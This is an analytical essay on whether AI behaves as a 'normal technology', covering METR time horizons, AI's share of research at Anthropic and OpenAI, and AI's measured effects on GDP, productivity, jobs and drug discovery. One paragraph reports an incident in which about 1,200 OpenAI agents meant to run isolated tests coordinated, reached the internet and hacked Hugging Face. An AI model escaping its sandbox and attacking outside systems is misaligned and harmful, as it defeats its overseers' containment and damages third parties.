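Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, starts from the work that AI must do outside the lab. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

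"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that do a particular job. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, as organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. A sudden advance in invention has little effect on the economy until the later stages follow.

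In their view, fashion hinders invention, as do shortages of computing power. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers might have the same problem if they all pursued the same popular idea.

Innovation is limited because many products can only improve through experience in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times to learn. Employees also carry much of a company's knowledge in their heads, so AI may have to learn each workplace separately.

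AI adoption is slowest where errors can kill. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to be slow. Even where the stakes are low, people often try AI without changing how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

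Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI research becomes. Suppose a technology takes five years to invent, five to turn into products and 20 to spread. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls from 30 years to 25.5. If product development also becomes ten times faster, the total is still 21 years. As in the bottleneck model, a scarce input limits the gain, and here that input is institutions.

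On this view the labs supply methods, and the companies and institutions that use AI decide most of what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor expect benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so they give a lab's internal progress much less weight than Chan and colleagues do. But little about the labs' profits follows from this argument, since a lab could become as rich as Google while its technology spread slowly.

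### Replies, and a change of emphasis

Growiec and colleagues question whether AI is a "normal" technology. They argue that earlier machines made human judgment more valuable, but AI that could do every essential mental task would replace it, and the economy would no longer have to wait for people to learn to use the technology. If they are right, the history of electricity is a good guide only until AI reaches that point. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will move to new tasks, mainly specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and that badly supervised AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. This is plausible while mistakes are common, but less so if AI becomes better than people at catching them.

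Another objection is that individuals can adopt AI before their institutions do. The writer Scott Alexander argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals were already consulting chatbots at work, including doctors, whose hospitals might take years to approve an official system. This shows that AI can reach safety-critical work quickly, but not that it quickly raises productivity, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still works with the same forms, staff and waiting lists.

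The most damaging replies concern the labs themselves, where the slow stages hardly apply because a lab can immediately use a new model in its own research. Harm can also start inside a lab, without any hospital or bank adopting the technology. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents that were supposed to be running security tests in isolation coordinated, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

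Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards their critics. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached "strong AGI", roughly AI that fully matches human abilities, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. They still disagreed, largely about when or whether that would happen. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. This was a significant concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had treated the speed of AI research as nearly irrelevant.

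A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL to study the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects. They plot opinions on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They say many AI chief executives ignore the obstacles, while some critics of AI treat existing institutions as fixed. They want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For instance, if clinical trials stop AI from curing diseases quickly, they would ask how to make trials faster.

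This position allows for much faster change than the 2025 essay did, because bottlenecks that people can remove don't set a fixed limit on speed. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. They still think forecasts of explosive progress rely too heavily on tasks with answers that are easy to check. When they had frontier agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If the agents start to pass, the group will lose one of its main reasons for doubting explosive progress inside the labs.

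## How much of AI research AI now does

The share of its research that a lab can hand over to AI bears more directly than any other measurement on whether it remains an ordinary technology company or becomes the centre of a transformation. As the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, a lab can use a new model for its own research before anyone else gets it. Rival labs can rent the model only once it is on sale. So if AI speeds up its own improvement, the advantage goes to the handful of companies that have the unreleased models and the computing power. Whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. If AI only writes code that people have already designed, a lab is a software company with good tools.

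### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long they take skilled humans, so that the results would mean something to people who don't follow benchmarks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

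chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The first results, in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

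A model with a 27-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish a 27-hour task unsupervised. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. Some work in a lab needs the higher success rate, because a mistake in the code for a large training run can waste weeks of computing.

Unlike most research, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of what colleagues have already tried. METR therefore advises reading "two hours" as the time a new hire would need, not someone who knows the project. A computer can check most of the answers, as it can in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI mainly found recent acceleration.

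METR has started to test judgment too. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first failure matters more here because designing good tests is a large part of an AI researcher's job. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on work that is hard to score, but nobody has a doubling time for that work.

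### Why long tasks are hard to measure

As of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost over a million dollars. By spring, METR had run out of harder tasks and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours. If the current trend continues, time horizons will reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. METR would then need tasks of that length and people to complete them.

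The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours.

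Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend, when models were crossing that range, weaker evidence of progress, but it doesn't explain the later growth.

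### What the labs count

Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers lines in the company's main codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and excludes scripts and experimental code. The lines not traced to Claude include some that other programs generated. Anthropic's October prospectus put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% for September.

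These figures don't show who decided what the code should do. By this kind of count, compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades. The volume of code is no better a guide to AI's contribution. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The prospectus gives a multiple of over 45 for the third quarter. If both multiples measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, while revenue grew by less than 50%.

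Kwa, one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, has modelled what the eightfold rise in code output implies, though some of his colleagues disagree. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each line still needs as much other work as before, they could only double their output even if coding now took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work sped up too, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would once have done without, such as quick tests of ideas that mostly fail.

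Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development as a whole in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured reached full autonomy.

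So Claude was assessing Claude's work, using records that Anthropic hasn't published. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than it was. Over 90% of the work was already rated as collaboration between people and AI or higher, and a modest improvement can move such a task into the "led" category, where the index counts all of it. The index tracks who does the work but doesn't measure how much faster it gets done. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

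Some of Anthropic's smaller experiments are more informative, because they compare Claude with people on the same problem. In one, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude is now plainly better than people at this task, where the goal and the score are fixed in advance.

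Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often spot a researcher's mistake, but it would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

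OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person in the research division worked, 龙玥 reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article on a Chinese business news site. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours (Fortune, 2026), and they handed very little high-level planning to agents.

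In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

That would put OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own work at around two hours, far below 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% reliability, where benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from research tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But a gap this large is good evidence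 that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what an agent can do unaided on a lab's real work. Naam has no comparable figures for Anthropic, which hasn't released any.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The labs also ask their staff how much AI helps, but a METR study gives good reason to distrust the answers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

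The trial is out of date as a guide to current tools, because its developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could do far less unaided than current agents. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included zero. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the new trial missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR (2026) has since looked at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

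The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant because Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain in output comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The company expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report and judged the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

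### The arithmetic of partial automation

Even a correct figure for AI's share of the work says little about speed until we know what happens to the rest. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, and people do the remainder at the old pace, then

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Under Amdahl's law, if AI instantly did the tasks that now take 26% of the time, the whole process would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

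| Share of work done by AI | AI twice as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

At 90%, the limit is a tenfold speedup. The formula requires shares of the time the work used to take, but Anthropic built its index from a sample of tasks, so 1.35 is only a rough ceiling on the speedup from the tasks Claude leads.

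At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more ideas than they can pursue. Claude now also checks every proposed change. A test on past incidents found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs before they reached users.

Experiments set another limit, because faster researchers still have to wait for training runs unless the lab has spare chips to run more at once. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such counts. Agents use up chips too. At OpenAI's public prices, the tenth of its researchers who use agents most each use over $7,000 of agent time a day, and a few use up to $23,000. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days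 would cost $1.75m. A university or a small start-up couldn't match that for even a few dozen people, whatever models it had access to.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied AI's overall effect on research at Anthropic, which gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's work probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

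A doubling of speed is compatible with the ceiling of 1.35 because, besides the 26% of work that Claude leads, people and Claude collaborate on about 64%. If the 26% takes no time and the remaining 10% hasn't changed, collaboration has to make the 64% only 1.6 times as fast for the whole to double in speed. That is well below the fourfold gain that staff report. It also suggests that most of the speed-up so far has come from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

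Outsiders can't check the finding, which weakens it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public record is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic and people it invited have seen.

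### Closing the loop as a business aim

Anthropic has a large interest in the answer. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that "closing the loop" is its core business plan, and a company that tells investors this before selling them shares would want to show progress towards it.

But Anthropic also has a reason to report slow progress. Its safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and a lab that admits to crossing such a threshold can expect more demanding precautions. In August 2026 the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's central estimate two months later was higher, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate also surprised people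 with no commercial interest in the result. Its own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of at most 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be just a story for investors, but the estimate is partly secret and has a wide range, so the effect could still be small.

A doubling of research speed would make Anthropic central only if its rivals didn't get the same benefit. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028, and Google says its models are helping to build their successors. Outsiders can't tell which lab is gaining most, because Anthropic publishes how much of the work Claude leads, OpenAI publishes how often agents finish their tasks, and the two figures can't be compared. METR has measured the acceleration at one lab, but finding out whether that lab is gaining a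 lead would require the same access to its competitors.

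## Measured effects on work, output and science

METR found a large effect at Anthropic, where most of the research involves AI. Elsewhere in the American economy, three quarters of businesses don't use AI, and most of those that do have only added it to existing work. By late 2026, researchers had measured real gains on particular tasks, and spending on data centres clearly showed up in the growth figures. Any effect of AI use on national output was much harder to find.

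### How many people use AI

Surveys put AI use in American workplaces between 16% and 53%, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the figure was 25.0% by early December, and that 28.2% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

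Gallup polls a random sample of employees rather than firms. In August, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The February poll sampled 23,717 people, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026).

Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from firm size. If a town has nine shops with two employees each and a hospital with 82, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of the town's employers use it, but 82% of its workers have an employer that does. If half the hospital's staff use AI themselves, that is 41% of the town's workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption last winter at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. That is still below the roughly 41% of individuals who said in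 another survey, in November 2025, that they used generative AI for work, a figure that *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares with the Census data. Some of them may have been using it without their employer's knowledge.

The wording of the question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements counts as a user under the new question but probably didn't under the old one. We therefore can't measure how fast adoption has grown since 2024 by comparing the headline figures.

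Most use is also shallow. In May, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed to their company's operating profit had hardly changed in a year. Neither survey measured productivity directly, and the software developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own. Still, the answers fit what happened in the early years of electric motors, before owners rebuilt their factories.

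These figures could reflect the early stage of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A quarter of firms have adopted AI within about four years of ChatGPT's release, which is faster than factories adopted electric motors. Any such change can't be far along, though, if five out of six employees don't use AI on a normal day.

### Growth and the data-centre boom

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This rate extends growth of about 1.1% in three months over a full year. Ye, Tol and Wang use a slightly lower figure, 4.1%, for an AI-driven industrial revolution, but theirs is a lasting rate of growth in income per person.

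Much of the excitement about these figures comes from investment. In the first official estimate for the quarter, business spending on computers and related equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). However, GDP counts only what a country produces. Imported parts usually make up about three-quarters of spending on a data centre, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. At that proportion, a company that spends $100m on a data centre raises investment by $100m but GDP by only $25m.

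*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, adds up spending on software, data centres, power plants and computers, then subtracts net imports of computer equipment. Axios reports the results in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, this spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after imports, out of total growth of 2.1%.

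Other economists have reached very different answers, mostly because they count different things. Knightley (2026) calculates AI's share of US economic growth in several ways for the year to the second quarter of 2026 in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* He also cites a widely quoted figure for early 2025 from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, quoted by TechRadar, is at the other extreme.

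| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Technology's share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Knightley, all information equipment, software and data centres | Year to mid-2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to mid-2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, computers and software only | Year to mid-2026 | Yes | 36% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
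| Hatzius | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |

About a third looks like a fair estimate for the first half of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal in the third quarter, so the figure may have been much lower then, despite the fast growth. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic. AI also raises consumer spending indirectly, because people spend more when their shares go up. Knightley puts this effect at roughly 0.4% of GDP. By contrast, only 2% to 3% of American households pay for an AI tool.

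These effects come from building AI, and would be the same if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. The telecoms boom shows how quickly such investment can fall. American telecoms companies' investment rose from $47bn in 1995 to $121bn in 2000, then fell to $49bn by 2002, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The internet became as important as the builders had hoped, but several of them went bankrupt first. The present boom makes the labs and their suppliers important to the American economy whatever their models can do, because a sudden fall in spending would hurt growth.

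If AI were having the effect Hassabis predicts, growth would be above 7% a year and the effect would be obvious without economic analysis. An industrial revolution at the original speed would not be visible in quarterly growth figures. British growth per person rose by 0.3 percentage points between the second half of the eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its growth estimate for this one quarter by three times as much.

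### Output per hour

If AI makes people more productive, output per hour should rise. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% over the previous twelve years and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore only returned to its long-run average, and the improvement began before ChatGPT existed. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

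If AI were already transforming office work, we should see it first in the industries most exposed to AI, so comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national average. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much of their work AI could affect, with finance, information and professional services among the most exposed and construction, transport and hotels among the least. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but it also did before generative AI, and the gap hasn't clearly widened.

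Official statistics might still miss AI's effect on output, because they measure services badly. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and halves its price. If its clients get as many contracts as before, its revenue from them also halves. Statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue, so unless they adjust fully for the lower price, they will record a fall in output. They can also attribute AI's contribution to the wrong part of the economy, for instance by recording it as extra output from a bank that bought the software. These problems are good reasons to expect official figures to understate a moderate effect, but they could hardly hide several years of doubled growth.

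By Crafts's figures, computers at their peak added 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker. An AI effect of that size would probably be noticeable after two or three years. It could have begun in 2026, but no one could prove it yet, particularly since the Bureau of Labor Statistics has already raised its third-quarter growth estimate from 3.6% to 4.9%.

### Pay and jobs

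In the third quarter, workers' pay and benefits were 52.7% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour had grown by 2.4% but real hourly pay by only 0.7%. Growiec and colleagues expect transformative AI to push incomes in this direction, but the decline may not be due to AI, because labour's share had already fallen from 66.2% in late 1960 and was mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001 (quoted in EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*).

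Large-scale replacement of workers should make this share fall by several points in a few years. It fell by one point between the first and third quarters of 2026, which is fast. But profits vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and two quarters are too few to tell a new trend from an old one.

It is hard to establish how many layoffs AI has caused. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs found 208,000 job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals American employers make in an ordinary month. Over a slightly longer period, Goldman estimates, construction employment linked to data centres rose 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

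Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI depend heavily on what companies choose to say. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. AI models were improving throughout those months, so their abilities can't explain the 97% fall. As Knightley notes, Challenger points out that blaming AI can please investors but put off employees and applicants. Companies may have decided that blaming AI was no longer worthwhile.

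The count also misses jobs that employers never advertise. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries in June, more than twice the average number of declared layoffs. Young people would suffer most from a hiring freeze. In July, 9.7% of recent graduates aged 20 to 24 were unemployed, compared with 2.7% of all graduates, but new graduates always take time to find work. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports stronger evidence from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found in August that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, a small part of the workforce, was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

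Mass unemployment would show up in the data much sooner than a rise in productivity, because surveys pick up a lost job within weeks. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Goldman's economists, who say an "AI-driven layoff wave" has yet to arrive. The data support them, so we can say with some confidence that AI hadn't replaced a large part of the American workforce by the autumn of 2026.

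### Experiments at work

Unlike national statistics, an experiment can show what would have happened without AI. Marciniak summarises two of the best-known experiments. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and graders scored their work 18% higher. Participants who had done worst on an earlier task without AI gained the most.

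Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer-support agents during text chats with real customers. A software company was introducing the assistant to its 5,172 agents in stages, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. Agents who used it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved a lot, while the best agents became only slightly faster and in some cases gave slightly worse answers.

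Neither result applies directly to a whole company, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. A colleague who has to approve the press release, for example, may be no quicker. The employer also gains only if the time saved goes into something useful.

The most thorough trial so far took place in Swedish breast-cancer clinics. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The clinics randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan for risk, so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the riskiest.

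Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results also showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those radiologists had missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. It will take much longer to establish whether fewer women die. Even so, this is unusually good evidence that AI can improve skilled work while saving labour.

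The clinics enrolled their first patients in April 2021, so the software they tested was nearly five years old when the final results came out. The other two experiments also tested early systems: Noy and Zhang used the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the support agents' assistant relied on a still older language model. If the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured in November 2026 held for the two years a typical study takes from first data to publication, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that period. An experiment can therefore show that AI helped with a task, but a poor result is weak evidence of what today's models could do.

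Official figures are newer but have a similar problem. GDP for July to September can't reflect a model released in October, and few customers will have reorganised their work around one that came out in June. No statistic available in December 2026 can measure the economic effect of that autumn's models.

### AlphaFold and the search for new drugs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. For decades, biologists worked out these shapes by methods such as firing X-rays at protein crystals, which could take years for a single protein. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had found with these methods.

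AlphaFold also uses evidence from evolution. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two distant points on the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one point needs a matching change at the other. AlphaFold combines many such clues to predict where each atom goes. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for the work.

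A biologist who once needed a year and a specialist laboratory to get a rough idea of a protein's shape can now look it up in minutes, though laboratories still check the shapes that matter. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and concluded that AlphaFold speeds up laboratory work without replacing it, since even some high-confidence predictions were wrong in important details. Most of the benefit went to others, as it usually does with innovations in Nordhaus's figures, but DeepMind gave it away deliberately.

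Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that fits it, but doesn't show whether blocking that protein will cure the disease or whether the molecule will damage the liver. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to turn AlphaFold into medicines, has not yet answered these questions. Hassabis said in January 2025 that he hoped to have its drugs in human trials by the end of that year. According to the 澎湃新闻 report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), in October 2026 the company was still doing the studies it needs to apply for its first human trial, and planned to apply and start the trial by the end of the year.

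Isomorphic raised $2.1bn in May 2026, and it says its latest system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a drug fits a protein in the hardest cases. But the animal and safety tests that regulators require take about as long for a well-designed molecule as for a poor one.

The drug that has got furthest is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a specialist company rather than a frontier lab, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. The result was promising but far from conclusive, because each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Insilico announced that it had dosed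 the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well.

Insilico began the rentosertib project in 2019 and had a molecule ready for safety testing about 18 months later. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, the whole process will have taken around eleven years. An AI that did the design work in an afternoon would have cut that to about nine and a half years.

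AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since only about one in ten that enter human trials ever reaches patients. The early evidence is mixed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. That is similar to the rate for other drugs, though only about ten AI-discovered molecules had got that far. AI may so far be better at designing molecules than at understanding disease.

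### Proofs that a computer can check

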